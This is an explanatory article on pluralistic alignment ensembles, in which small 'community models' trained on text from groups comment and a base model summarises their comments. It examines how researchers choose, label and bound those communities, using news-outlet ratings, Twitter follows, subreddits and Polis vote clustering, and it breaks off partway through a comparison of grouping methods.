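# Choosing and bounding the communities in a pluralistic ensemble of AI models

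## What is an ensemble of community models, and where does the choice of groups enter?

A pluralistic ensemble is an AI system that answers contested questions by consulting several small language models, called community models, each of which represents a different community. The community models write comments, and a large general model, called the base model, reads them and writes the answer that the user sees. The idea comes from pluralistic alignment, a line of research that tries to make AI reflect how people disagree, because the usual training methods push a model towards one averaged preference. To make a community model, researchers train a small language model further on text from or about one group, such as articles from left-leaning news outlets or writing about African cultures. Someone has to decide which groups get a model before any user asks a question.

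A single model asked whether to shut down 4chan, an anonymous internet forum notorious for harassment and conspiracy theories, answers from the mixture of opinions left by its training. *Modular Pluralism* (Feng, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) reports that single models told to reflect diverse values often followed a template of "on the one hand", "on the other" and "therefore". The paper's system, also named Modular Pluralism, first collected six comments on 4chan from six community models. The arguments varied: a private site's owners may remove what they like; the site spread false stories in 2016 but also serves free speech; closing a public forum violates democratic principles; closure could backfire and drive users somewhere more hidden; hate speech justifies action but the First Amendment limits it; and the forum has helped in natural disasters and the proper authorities should decide.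 The base model then summarized the comments in one paragraph, which included public safety, free speech, the owners' discretion and the risk of backfiring, but left out the disaster relief and the legal procedure.

### Three things "pluralistic" can mean

That paragraph is pluralistic in one sense only. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, separate three.

Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, the range of opinions that a public finds acceptable at a given time. A model is Overton-pluralistic if it presents every reasonable answer to a question. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but not conclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. Steerable pluralism lets a user name a perspective, such as a culture, a value or a school of thought, and get an answer that faithfully follows from it. A model is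 distributionally pluralistic if it gives each answer as often as some reference population does. If 30% of that population would close 4chan, the model should favour closing it 30% of the time.

Each of these definitions leaves a choice open. For the Overton window, someone must set the level of support at which an answer counts as reasonable, and Sorensen and colleagues allow further top-down restrictions for safety. For steering, someone must list the permitted perspectives. For frequencies, someone must name the population, and Sorensen and colleagues ask who that would be for a general product like ChatGPT.

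### How Modular Pluralism works

Feng and colleagues built one architecture that serves all three kinds of pluralism. They start with k bodies of text (six by default), D_1 to D_k, each meant to represent a community, and k copies of the same small model, Mistral-7B, which has seven billion parameters. They train copy i to predict the next word in D_i, which gives community model c_i. Given a user's question q, each community model writes a comment m_i. The next step depends on the kind of pluralism.

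For Overton pluralism, the base model receives the question and all k comments and summarises them. The instruction is to comment on the situation "with the help of the following passages", which does not require the summary to reflect every passage.

For steerable pluralism, the base model first picks the comment that best reflects the perspective the user named, then uses that comment, and none of the others, to write its answer.

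For distributional pluralism, the base model answers a multiple-choice question k times, each time with a different comment in front of it. Each pass yields a distribution d_i, the probabilities that the base model puts on the options. The system then averages them:

d = Σ w_i d_i

where w_i is the weight of community i and the weights add up to 1. Feng and colleagues suggest population shares as weights, for instance the proportions of registered Democrats, Republicans and independents. It matters that d_i belongs to the base model. The community never votes directly; its comment only shifts how the base model votes.

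The weights can change the ensemble's answer. Suppose three comments lead the base model to favour closing 4chan with probabilities 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4. Equal weights give an average of 0.53, a narrow yes, but weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 give 0.49, a narrow no.

The base model needs no retraining. The system uses only the base model's text and, for the averages, its answer probabilities, so the base model can be a company's closed model. Covering another community takes one more small model.

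### What the tests found

To measure coverage, Feng and colleagues used Value Kaleidoscope, a collection of situations that comes with a list of the values at stake in each. A separate model, one that judges whether one sentence implies another, went through each answer sentence by sentence. A value counted as covered if at least one sentence implied it. Over 3,132 situations the ensemble raised coverage by 68.5% on average. They attach no baseline to that figure. They do give gains over the strongest of their three baselines, which were 27.8% and 50.3% on their two main base models, LLaMA2-13B and ChatGPT. (The baselines were the base model alone, the base model with an instruction to be diverse, and a router that sends each question to a single community model.)

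These are relative gains from a low base. LLaMA2-13B alone covered 17.1% of the listed values and the ensemble covered 29.4%, so the ensemble still missed most of them. With the smaller LLaMA2-7B as the base model, the ensemble lowered coverage from 16.8% to 15.0%. The scores also depend on the implication model. Switching to a different one raised the ChatGPT ensemble's score from 29.0% to 54.9%, although it still beat the baselines.

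Steering improved less. On survey questions from the United States, the ensemble with ChatGPT matched a named demographic group's most common answer 56.4% of the time, compared with 53.1% for ChatGPT alone.

The distributional test compared the system's answers with national survey results. It used the Jensen-Shannon distance, the square root of the average divergence of two distributions from their midpoint, which is 0 when the distributions match and grows as they become more different. The ensemble reduced this distance by 14.9% on average. For the version of LLaMA2-13B without preference training, the distance was 0.329 with the model alone, 0.317 with a prompt that named the country, and 0.274 with the ensemble, whose prompt also named the country. All six communities had equal weights for every target nation, so the improvement cannot come from matching the weights to population shares.

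A model that matches a national average also doesn't necessarily represent the groups within the nation accurately. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give a hypothetical case of two equal-sized groups, where 80% of one and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that swaps the two groups' percentages gets both groups badly wrong but still matches the overall 50%.

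The base model's final answer reflects only some of what the community models contribute. Feng and colleagues found that, on average, 51.2% of comments implied at least one sentence of the final answer. This is a lenient test, since a comment with five arguments passes if one survives. They also found that 33.8% of the sentences in final answers followed from no comment and had been added by the base model. Some of these additions are useful. In an example about putting an injured animal out of its misery, the base model added the view that humans have no business deciding when an animal's life ends. Feng and colleagues consider this a strength, because the base model fills gaps left by the community models. But it also means that about a third of the answer comes from the general model, whose narrowness was the reason for consulting communities.

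Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues (2025), in *VITAL*, found a larger loss at the same step. On health questions, the comments from the six community models together covered 47.8% of the relevant values, but the final answers covered between 15% and 25%, depending on the preference-trained base model. They attributed much of the loss to the base model's sensitivity to the order of the comments.

### Later tests on newer models

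The base models in the 2024 experiments are now obsolete, and later results are weaker. In the same health study, Shetty and colleagues compared the ensemble with a plain instruction to be pluralistic on eight base models, including two sizes of Qwen2.5. The preference-trained versions of all eight had better coverage with the instruction. ChatGPT scored 32.2% with the instruction and 18.1% with the ensemble, and the smallest gap was on LLaMA3-8B, at 27.4% against 24.5%. Some of the gap is due to length. ChatGPT's answers averaged 11.6 sentences with the instruction and 5.2 with the ensemble, and longer answers have more chances to pass a test that looks for any sentence implying a value. But the ensemble also had no clear lead when human annotators compared pairs of answers directly.

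Because the community models had no special training in health, Zhong, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare*, also reran the original general-purpose test with LLaMA2-13B. Their ensemble reached 22.2% coverage, compared with 29.4% in the original paper. This 7.2-point gap between two runs of nominally the same method is a reason not to rely on differences of a few points.

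The most recent comparison comes from Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*. They rebuilt Modular Pluralism with Qwen3-14B as the base model and scored it on a revised set of situations with a slightly different coverage measure:

| System | Coverage score | Score on OP-Bench, a separate test of represented views |
|---|---|---|
| Modular Pluralism with Qwen3-14B | 39.2 | 0.389 |
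| GPT-5.4, with a prompt for several views | 39.2 | 0.441 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, with a prompt for several views | 34.0 | 0.421 |
| Qwen3-8B, after training for coverage | 47.2 | 0.428 |

The last row is the method that Fu and colleagues propose. Its training data and the test situations come from the same collection, which gives it an advantage on coverage. On OP-Bench, where it has no such advantage, GPT-5.4 scores higher than it does, and the ensemble comes last.

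So far, nobody has shown that six small community models cover more views than a strong single model prompted for several views. None of these three studies put community models around a base model as strong as GPT-5.4, so we don't know whether a better summariser would make the ensemble competitive. The ensemble does have a list of components that an outsider can inspect. Wu and Bodhwani acknowledge this, and add that modularity shifts the coverage problem to whoever chose the components.

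### Four places where someone chooses

The first choice is the list of groups, which fixes k and the name of every model in the pool. The default list in Modular Pluralism divides news and Reddit into left, centre and right. To represent cultures instead, Feng and colleagues used a collection of cultural descriptions to make one model per continent. The method gives no reason to prefer either list.

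The next choice is the boundary rule, which determines whose text or judgments belong to a group already on the list. Sorting by continent, for example, groups Morocco with Nigeria and separates it from Syria. A rule based on language or religion would draw the groups differently, and the resulting "African" model would write different comments under the same name.

A community as a whole does not write a training corpus, so someone also picks a proxy, the text that represents it. A country's left, for example, can be represented by newspapers or by forum posts. The two sources are not interchangeable even in a narrow technical sense, since comments from the Reddit models made it into the final answer 57.7% of the time and comments from the news models did 44.7% of the time.

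The last choice is how to weight the groups, and it is the only choice that appears in the formula. Equal weights are also a choice, and their effect depends on the list of groups, since a group listed twice counts twice. The summarising mode has no explicit weights, but if the order of the comments affects what ends up in the summary, whoever sets the order is implicitly weighting them. In steering, the base model picks one comment, which gets all the weight.

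Of the four, the list of groups is the hardest to repair later. Any weighted average of the three probabilities for closing 4chan, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4, lies between 0.4 and 0.7. But if a group absent from the pool makes up half the population and only 10% of its members favour closure, while the other half of the population is evenly split, the true figure is 0.30. No set of weights on the three existing models can reach it. Wu and Bodhwani make the general point that reweighting can move probability among the answers that the pool represents but cannot create support for one that it omits. Steering also fails, because a user who asks for the missing perspective gets the nearest available comment, with no sign that it is a substitute.

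In the summarising mode, the base model can partly make up for a missing group because it adds material of its own, and it may well know the group's argument from its general training. But the user then reads the base model's idea of what the group thinks, which a single model would have supplied without any ensemble. The only real remedy within the architecture is to train another community model, as Feng and colleagues did for Asian and African cultures, and someone has to notice the gap first.

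### The same choices in a debate between personas

Instead of training a model for each community, some systems have one model play several people. According to the survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), designers usually create each persona by specifying a background, a personality and a stance in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. This takes little effort, and its coverage of values is close to that of the trained models. When Shetty and colleagues replaced the six community models with six role-played agents on the same small model, the comments covered 44.2% of the values, compared with 47.8% for the community models. Ten agents covered 49.4%.

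The list of groups is still there, but it has moved into a prompt or a table of attributes. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) draws 500 personas at random from every combination of five ages, three genders, six countries, three social classes, four ideologies and high or low scores on five personality traits. The six countries do not include Indonesia, and the four ideologies are the corners of a left-right and libertarian-authoritarian square, so none of the 34,560 possible people is Indonesian or a political centrist. The personas in *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) are neutral, Republican or Democratic Americans. The prompt assigns each a set of trusted news outlets, so outlets again serve as a proxy, though without any training on their text. In the debate experiment of *ExpertIVS* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash plays eight participants whose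 profiles come from individual records in the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. Basing personas on real answers is better than basing them on a label, but the researchers still picked the eight, and a single record has to represent, for example, the immigrants of Germany.

Zhong and colleagues go furthest in removing the designer from the choice of groups. In their system, a language model generates six personas for each question, such as a "Public Health Steward" with a utilitarian outlook and a duty to reduce harm to the population. These personas covered 30.0% of the values in the general-purpose test, compared with 22.2% for the rerun ensemble. But the model now chooses the groups, and it can omit one just as a designer can. No real group corresponds to the Public Health Steward, so no actual community could check whether the system represented its view correctly.

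## Who has chosen the groups so far, and whose text stands for them?

Researchers have chosen the groups, usually from those that others had already labelled for another purpose. For example, the six default models in *Modular Pluralism* cover left, centre and right, with one news model and one Reddit model for each. The news labels come from two websites that rate news outlets, by way of two earlier projects.

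### Where "left", "centre" and "right" come from

The six collections of text come from an earlier study with the same first author. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) asked whether a political slant in training text carries over into classifiers that detect hate speech and misinformation. They gathered left, centre and right text from news and from Reddit, and trained existing models further on each collection. They then tested the models on the political compass, a 62-statement questionnaire that places respondents on a social axis and an economic axis. They also used a classifier to remove potentially hateful text, to avoid building hateful models.

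The news part is older still. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *POLITICS*, had assembled it to train a model that recognises ideology in text. They picked 11 United States outlets for their popularity and their spread of ideologies, took the ideologies from the rating websites AllSides and Ad Fontes Media, and reduced them to three categories. They collected what the outlets published between January 2000 and June 2021, kept the articles on US politics, and thinned out the larger categories until each contributed about the same amount:

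| Label | Outlets | Articles after balancing |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Daily Kos, Huffington Post, CNN, The Washington Post, The New York Times | 779,499 |
| Centre | USA Today, Associated Press, The Hill | 772,194 |
| Right | The Washington Times, Fox News, Breitbart | 779,859 |

Each article takes the label of its outlet, so articles from Daily Kos, a progressive activist site, get the same label as those from The New York Times. The Associated Press, a news agency that writes for other newsrooms, and The Hill supply 78% of the articles labelled centre. A model trained on these articles learns how agency reporters and congressional correspondents write, which tells us little about what American moderates think.

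For Reddit, Feng and colleagues used Shen and Rose's 2021 lists of left-leaning and right-leaning subreddits. For the centre, they used subreddits that are not about politics, whose posters may hold any political views. This becomes a problem if the weights follow party registration, because the independents' share would go to news agency copy and non-political forums.

Training on news and training on Reddit also affect a model differently. On axes that run from -10 to 10, Feng and colleagues found that further training on Reddit moved RoBERTa by an average of 1.60 points on social questions, while news moved it by 0.64. On economic questions, news moved it more, by 0.90 points compared with 0.61 for Reddit. They suspect that newspapers report more on the economy while forums argue more about culture. If so, the issues that separate "left" from "right" models are partly different for news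 and for Reddit.

The date of the text also matters. When the same researchers split each collection at 20 January 2017, the day Donald Trump took office, most of the models trained on the later text ended up further from the political centre than those trained on the earlier text. The news in the POLITICS dataset ends in June 2021, so it doesn't show how left-leaning or right-leaning outlets covered later events.

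Reusing these labels made sense for training ideology classifiers and for studying slanted training data, since both require texts that differ clearly in ideology. A pool meant to represent people who disagree also needs an argument that these are the people to consult. *Modular Pluralism* adopts the six collections as its default without making that argument. Its limitations section acknowledges that other definitions of community could matter equally and that collecting large amounts of text for a community might be hard.

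The inherited list affected the results. When the ensemble imitated survey respondents with a given attribute, its accuracy was on average 8.9% higher than the strongest baseline's, but 12.8% higher when the attribute was a political party. Its match with national opinion improved most for the United States (25.8%) and least for Nigeria (9.3%). The researchers link both patterns to the content of the default pool.

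### One model per continent

They added cultural communities partly because the result for Nigeria was weak. They divided CultureBank, a collection of texts about cultures published by Shi and colleagues in 2024, by continent and trained one community model on each part. They gave no reason for dividing it this way.

With ChatGPT as the base model, the political pool covered 29.0% of the listed values, the continental pool 25.8%, and the two together 37.8%. The combined pool contains more models, so we can't tell how much of its lead comes from culture and how much from having more comments to summarise. Surprisingly, the continental pool alone matched national surveys from around the world slightly less well than the American political pool did (distances of 0.322 and 0.316, where smaller is better). The combined pool did better than either, with a distance of 0.300.

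Adding a model for a single continent to the political pool had a clearer effect. When the researchers added an Asian model, the distance from the surveys fell by an average of 5.2% for Japan and India. When they added an African model, it fell by an average of 6.7% for Nigeria and Kenya. The match with other countries held steady. This is the best evidence for the claim that an ensemble can start with a poor list of communities and repair it later. The repair took little work because CultureBank already existed.

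### Party supporters on Twitter

The idea of training a model on a community's text and then asking it questions predates the ensembles. In *CommunityLM*, Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) built one model of Republicans and one of Democrats, hoping to help the two sides understand each other. They represented each side with tweets by ordinary users, which are closer to a community's own voice than a newspaper is.

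Twitter does not record party membership, so Jiang and colleagues inferred it from whom people follow. They started with 1,074,650 active users in the United States and a list of 930 politicians' accounts. A user counted as a Democrat if they followed at least six Democratic politicians and no Republican ones, and as a Republican if they followed at least two Republican politicians and no Democratic ones. The thresholds differ because the researchers took into account a Pew Research Center estimate that Democrats on Twitter outnumber Republicans by 2.65 to 1. Their rule gave a ratio of 2.53 to 1.

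The rule also left most people out. It labelled 182,788 Democrats and 72,186 Republicans, about 24% of the sample. The rest followed too few politicians, or followed some from both parties. Someone who follows ten Democrats and one Republican senator belongs to neither community, although a pollster would probably find them easy to classify. Jiang and colleagues accurately call the people they kept "committed partisan" members, so presenting their model as the voice of Democrats in general would go beyond what they claimed.

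Unlike most community models, these two were checked against a survey of the people they were meant to represent. The American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, had asked 3,080 adults in April 2020 how warmly they felt towards 16 public figures and 14 groups. For each of these 30 items, the two models completed a phrase such as "Joe Biden is the" a thousand times, and a classifier scored the sentiment of the completions. The scores were used to predict which party's supporters had rated the item more warmly. Averaged over five runs, the predictions were 97.3% correct with the best of four phrasings and 84.7% correct with the worst.

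The agreement is good, but the question was easy. Simply searching each party's tweets for surnames and averaging the sentiment of the hits got 28 of the 30 items right (93.3%). Because each item had only two possible answers, the test doesn't show whether the models capture the spread of opinion within a party. It did expose one distortion, as both models rated Andrew Yang, a candidate in the 2020 Democratic primary, very highly. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the kind of people who use Twitter.

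They name the red-and-blue split as a limitation and hope to extend the method to other American communities. *Geospatial AI, Dataverse Metadata, and the Study of Place-Based Government* (2026) suggests training such models for states, metropolitan areas or congressional districts, because social media posts come with coordinates or a location in the user's profile. However, the people of a congressional district may not form a community with a shared outlook.

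### Subreddits, by hand and by the thousand

Subreddits have an advantage over every group described so far because their members created them. Users often start a new subreddit after a dispute over topics or norms in an existing one, so the split reflects a difference they cared about.

For *ComPO*, Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) chose 187 subreddits by hand to get groups that discuss similar topics but want different answers. Of these, 71 are on science, 63 on politics, 37 on gender and sexuality, 11 on finance and five on history. The political subreddits are variously based on leanings (r/Conservative), issues (r/gunpolitics), countries (r/ukpolitics) and support for one politician (r/SandersForPresident), so one person can belong to several. Kumar and colleagues trained one model for each of the five themes, rather than one for each subreddit, and put the subreddit's name before each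 question.

They use votes as a proxy for preference. For each question posted in a subreddit, they looked for pairs of comments in which the later one had at least twice as many upvotes. Earlier comments have more time to collect votes, so a later comment that still gets more is a fairly clear sign of preference. They say they worked with groups because academic researchers could not feasibly collect enough preference data from individuals, and because group-level votes raise fewer privacy problems.

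Giving a model the community's name helped modestly. Human judges preferred the answers of the model given the name in 46.5% of cases and those of an otherwise similar model in 37.1%. The gap was widest for r/Conservative (50.6% against 27.6%). In another test, GPT-4 compared answers written under the right subreddit's name with answers written under a random subreddit's name. It preferred the answers written under the random name 41% of the time in politics and 48% in finance. If the name made no difference, the figure would be 50%.

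Kumar and colleagues wanted community members as judges but could not recruit enough of them. Instead, they looked for people who resembled the members. For r/AskWomen, for example, they looked for women who use Reddit. Of these judges, 58% used the subreddit at least occasionally, and the others browsed it for five to ten minutes before starting. The training data therefore came from a proxy for the members, and a different proxy judged the results for a good part of the test.

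*CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) tests whether models can predict the preferences of 6,919 subreddits, which were not selected by hand. Lin and Wei kept posts with at least ten comments, then had GPT-4o summarize each group's shared values and worldview from its 50 most upvoted posts. This method avoids relying on a list of American political parties and covers far more groups than any other system discussed here, although models did worse on the small ones. However, each community is represented by a language model's summary of its most popular posts. Lin and Wei justify working at the community level by arguing that members of social groups largely share values. The test depends on this assumption, and vote totals cannot confirm it because Reddit publishes only a comment's net score.

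### Why the groups follow the labels

In all of these systems, the groups match a label already attached to the text: an outlet's rating, a politician's followers, a subreddit's name, or a continent. Persona systems do the same with survey records, as in the debate described earlier between eight World Values Survey respondents.

There is a reasonable case for working this way. Ready-made text costs little, and other researchers can rebuild the same groups and check the results. Using a third party's labels also makes it harder for designers to define the groups in ways that favor their own system. A list that starts with whatever exists can grow, as it did with the African and Asian models. Requiring a defensible list of communities first would probably have kept research teams from building anything so far.

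Communities that speak mostly offline, or on platforms that researchers can't collect from, have no labelled collection and so no model. Language filters also exclude communities. Kumar and colleagues discarded every post that was not in English, and Liu and colleagues collected only English articles. For the included groups, the amount of text affects how good the results are. The gender and sexuality subreddits supplied 706,981 training pairs and the history subreddits 28,645, and Kumar and colleagues suspect that the small history set explains their mixed results for history.

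This work is also harder to reproduce than it looks. Feng and colleagues in 2023 and Kumar and colleagues relied on Pushshift, an archive of Reddit, and Kumar and colleagues describe their copy from April 2023 as the last licensed public one. A builder who wants the same communities with current opinions has to get the text another way. Lin and Wei collected text up to September 2025 through Reddit's official interface, so the company's terms of access help determine which communities researchers can model.

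### How far the text is from the community

Even if the list of groups were right, the text could still misrepresent them, because the members who write are a small and unusual part of each group. Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2025) measured this gap in *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* by surveying active members. On r/politics, a very large forum for US political news, 74.4% of the shared content leaned liberal, while 58.6% of the members surveyed were liberal.

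Posts in the forum must link to an approved news outlet, and Zhao and colleagues judged the content by the leaning of the outlets. Their comparison is therefore evidence about news as a proxy for a community, as well as about Reddit. Two in five active members were not liberals, although the forum was full of links to liberal outlets, and a model trained on the linked articles would miss that.

Zhao and colleagues think self-censorship explains part of the gap. According to the spiral of silence theory, people who believe they are in the minority keep quiet for fear of isolation, which makes their view look rarer than it is and silences more of them. To test this, the researchers asked members of twelve political subreddits which side they took on topics such as abortion and military spending, what they thought the majority believed, and how likely they would be to post their view. People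 reported a high likelihood of posting in 47.2% of answers when they thought the majority agreed with them, and in 27.9% when they thought it did not. The difference was largest on affirmative action, where people were about four times as likely to share a view if they thought the majority held it.

If the liberals on r/politics spoke up at the first of these rates and everyone else at the second, liberals would make up 58.6% of the members but write about 71% of the posts, not far below the 74.4% that Zhao and colleagues observed. This calculation is rough because the two rates come from all twelve subreddits combined, they record what people said they would do, and some conservatives on r/politics may not feel outnumbered. The sample was also small, with 439 answers from 58 people, all in the United States.

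Votes have the same problem, since Zhao and colleagues found that members are also less likely to upvote a view they hold if they think it is unpopular in the subreddit. ComPO uses upvotes as its proxy, and CommunityBench uses them to choose the 50 posts GPT-4o reads. A profile written from the most upvoted posts will therefore tend to make a community look more united than it is, which will make Lin and Wei's premise that members share values look better supported than it is. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness. Since Reddit does not show who voted for what, they had to treat each subreddit as if it had a single preference.

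Moderators also shape the text. Across the twelve subreddits, they removed a median of 31.9% of submissions, ranging from 16.0% in r/conspiracy to 41.5% in r/changemyview. Much of this is presumably spam and rule-breaking, which no one would want in a community model. But members were less willing to voice minority views where moderators removed more, so strict moderation may narrow the text by deleting some posts and discouraging others.

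The distortion can reverse a conclusion, as in a case Zhao and colleagues take from press reports. In 2019 a racist photograph of the governor of Virginia surfaced, and social media users condemned him so uniformly that leading politicians called on him to resign. A poll found that most Virginians, and Black Virginians in particular, were more inclined to let him stay. A community model of Black Virginians trained on that week's posts would have generated the opposite of the view most of them gave pollsters.

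### What members could do that text cannot

In none of these systems did the group choose the text that represents it. Even the subreddits, which set their own boundaries, had no say in whether they would become training data or what a model would generate on their behalf. Jiang and colleagues come closest to addressing this, writing that their models are "no substitute for deeper engagement with a community" and describing them as an entry point.

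Unlike an outside builder, a group that built its own model could include text that never appeared on a public platform, drop posts that embarrass most of its members, and decide whose writing counts as typical. But whoever runs the project inside the group could leave out its dissenters, just as a moderator can, so choosing between outside and inside builders is partly choosing who filters the text.

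An outside team could take an easier step now, which is to ask community members to check what a model writes for their community. Zhao and colleagues needed topics that members would recognise as their own, so they had a language model propose some and then asked members of r/politics and r/worldnews to vet them. A short quiz screened out people who didn't know the subreddit. Of those who passed, 46 judged whether the topics were relevant, and another 63 saw each generated topic among four real ones and picked the one that seemed out of place. They picked the generated topic 18.8% of the time, about what guessing would give (20%). The builders of an ensemble could test a community model's comments in the same way, and also ask members, as the survey did, whether they agree with them. Because the answers are private, people who never post can take part.

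## How is the edge of a community drawn, and does the method change the result?

Asking members to check a model's comments only works if the builder knows who the members are. The boundary rule determines who counts as a member. Researchers use six main kinds of rule, and each needs different data.

Ruth, an invented example, is a retired bus driver in Ohio who calls herself a conservative. On Reddit she posts mostly in a forum about public transport. On Twitter she follows seven Democratic politicians who work on transport, and no Republicans. Most of the people she replies to online are motorists she argues with. Much of what she writes is about her bad knee and which streets have benches. When her city holds an online consultation on closing the main street to cars, she votes against the plan because her bus stop would move.

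| Boundary rule | What the builder needs | Ruth's group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-declared identity | A profile, tag or survey answer in which people describe themselves | Conservatives |
| Platform membership | A record of where people post | Public transport enthusiasts |
| Outside label | A third party's list or rating, and a way to link people to it | Democrats |
| Interaction | A record of who replies to whom | Motorists |
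| Similar text | A large amount of each person's writing | People with joint pain |
| Similar votes | Many people's answers to the same statements | Opponents of the car-free street |

The Democratic label comes from the rule that Jiang and colleagues used on Twitter, which requires a user to follow at least six Democratic politicians and no Republican ones. All six placements rest on true facts about Ruth, but a builder who wants a model of conservatives would get her text under only one of the rules.

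### Declarations, memberships and labels

Self-declaration is the only rule that lets people decide for themselves whether they belong. On Reddit, people can declare a political position with a flair, a short tag beside the username. *Predicting Political Ideology from Digital Footprints* (2022) uses 91,000 pairs of usernames and flairs, and lists the ways they can mislead. One person may have several accounts, and some users pick an ideology without taking the test meant to calibrate the choice. Self-declaration also leaves out people who never declare a position.

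Knowing someone's label also reveals little about what they think on a given issue. Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026), in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, estimated the political positions of 2,505 Debate.org users from both the ideology declared in their profiles and their profile answers to 48 questions on big political issues. Using both is sensible if the data allow it, though someone then has to decide which counts for more when they conflict.

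Platform membership doesn't depend on what people say about themselves. De Francisci Morales, Monti and Starnini (2021), in *No Echo in the Chambers of Political Interactions on Reddit*, identified supporters of Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton in 2016 by who posted in the forums devoted to each candidate. This rule suited the case unusually well because the main Trump forum admitted only his supporters and threatened to remove dissenters. Even so, 3,702 people had posted on both sides. The researchers assigned each of them to the candidate whose forum gave their comments the higher average score, and discarded ties. The method therefore classified these people by other users' votes, and had no category for people who supported both candidates or neither.

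Lin and Wei reject that restriction and treat an individual as a combination of several communities. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on community preferences and found that it simulated individual survey respondents more accurately than prompting did. On this view, Ruth is a conservative, a transport enthusiast and a person with a bad knee. That describes her better, but it makes an ensemble's averaging step harder. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a weighted average gives a population's opinion only if the groups don't overlap and together include everyone. If Ruth belongs to three groups and each group is weighted by its number of members, she counts three times.

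Outside labels are assigned without asking the person anything, so errors are hard to notice. You could not tell from the Twitter data that Ruth follows those politicians for their bus policies. Network researchers have a similar problem, because their standard practice is to treat recorded attributes of people as the true communities. Peel, Larremore and Clauset (2016) show in *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks* that the two are not the same, and that treating them as if they were causes both theoretical and practical problems.

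### Who replies to whom

Grouping people by their replies assumes that they mostly talk to others like themselves, which isn't true in American politics on Reddit. De Francisci Morales and colleagues looked at replies in r/politics between users whose side they knew, and found that 72% of Clinton supporters' replies went to Trump supporters. Chance alone would give about 66%, because Trump supporters wrote much of what there was to reply to. Clinton supporters were also more negative in tone when they replied to Trump supporters than to each other. An algorithm that groups people who often reply to one another would tend to put these opponents together.

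The type of disagreement also affects who replies to whom. *Navigating Multidimensional Ideologies with Reddit's Political Compass* (2024) studied forums whose users place themselves on two axes. In one forum, people with the same position on the social axis (libertarian to authoritarian) were up to 12% more likely to interact than chance predicts. On the economic axis, left and right were about 10% more likely than chance to interact with each other. Grouping people by their replies could therefore separate libertarians from authoritarians while mixing socialists with free-marketeers. *Political Discussions in Homogeneous and Cross-Cutting Communication Spaces* (2019) found both like-minded and cross-party talk among Clinton and Trump supporters, so the evidence doesn't support a general rule that people talk mostly with those who agree with them or mostly with those who don't.

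Better algorithms probably won't fix this. *Community detection in networks* (2014) compared the groups that popular algorithms find in networks with groups that already had labels, and every method matched them poorly. Peel and colleagues prove that no algorithm can be optimal for every task of this kind. A network of replies may contain real groups that differ from the labelled ones. Ruth and her motorists argue with each other and probably know each other's views well, which makes them a community in one ordinary sense, but a single model can't represent both sides of the argument.

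### Who writes alike, and who votes alike

To group people by their text, a program converts everything each person has written into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar writing gets similar numbers. It then groups the people whose numbers are close. This method works badly for people who write little. It can also group people who write about the same subject but hold opposing opinions, because residents who argue for and against closing a street use many of the same words.

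Votes are closer to opinion. The best-known system that groups people by votes is Polis, an open-source consultation platform that governments in Taiwan, Finland and elsewhere have used. Participants see short statements one at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass, and they can add statements of their own. The result is a large table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) describes the steps that follow:

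1. The software fills each gap in the table with the average vote on that statement.
2. It compresses the table to two dimensions, using principal component analysis, a method that keeps the directions in which people differ most. The method was not designed for agree-or-disagree data.
3. It groups people who are close together on the resulting map.

Some people end up in a group whose centre is far from their own position. The same work points to "fair clustering" algorithms designed to limit this.

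Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, analysed 119 Polis conversations and estimated that in those with a large and growing number of statements, the median participant voted on 15% of the statements available. For at least half the people in such a conversation, most of their row in the vote matrix is therefore filled with other people's average votes.

Polis also can choose only from two to five groups, so it can't conclude that a public has no real division. Of the 114 conversations with a recorded number of groups, 85 (74.6%) had two. To check these numbers, Gelauff recalculated them from the final votes for 112 conversations. He left out one step, in which Polis starts each calculation from the previous result. His count matched the reported one in 70 conversations, was higher in 33 and lower in nine. He doesn't claim that his numbers are more correct. He also couldn't recover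 who belonged to which group, because the published data don't include the intermediate results.

The organiser's choices can also change which group a person is placed in. When an organiser rejects a statement, the software ignores all the votes already cast on it. Gelauff counted 180,944 votes on statements that organisers later rejected, about 89% of them deliberate votes and the rest automatic ones by the statements' writers. If Ruth's organiser rejected the statements about bus stops, her remaining votes might put her with the supporters of the car-free street.

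Finally, people can vote the same way for different reasons. Elbouanani and colleagues give the example of a left-wing and a right-wing user who both oppose a tax increase, one because it burdens workers and the other because the state is overreaching. Grouping by votes puts them in the same community, although an ensemble would want both arguments. Votes can also divide people who share a label. *Graphical model-based clustering of categorical data* (2026) grouped members of the US Congress by their votes on 16 items and found five main clusters among the two parties, with 81% of members in three large clusters of 145, 125 and 83.

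### Five rules on the same data

These studies each use different people and platforms, so they can't show how much of the difference comes from the grouping rule. *RedditPersona* (Ghaffari, Goodarzi and colleagues, 2026) compares rules directly by applying five grouping methods to the same Reddit data and training a model on each result.

They collected 152,761 posts and about 16 million comments from 112 subreddits related to well-being in cities, after filtering out small and adult communities. They kept the 301,429 users who had written at least ten comments across at least two of the subreddits. They then grouped these users in five ways:

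- **Subreddit:** each user belongs to the subreddit where they are most active.
- **Shared subreddits:** an algorithm links users who take part in the same subreddits and looks for densely connected groups.
- **Text:** an algorithm groups users whose writing has similar embeddings.
- **Shared subreddits and text:** a blend of these two measures.
- **Replies:** an algorithm looks for densely connected groups in the network of who replies to whom.

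Self-declared identity, outside labels and votes are not in the comparison.

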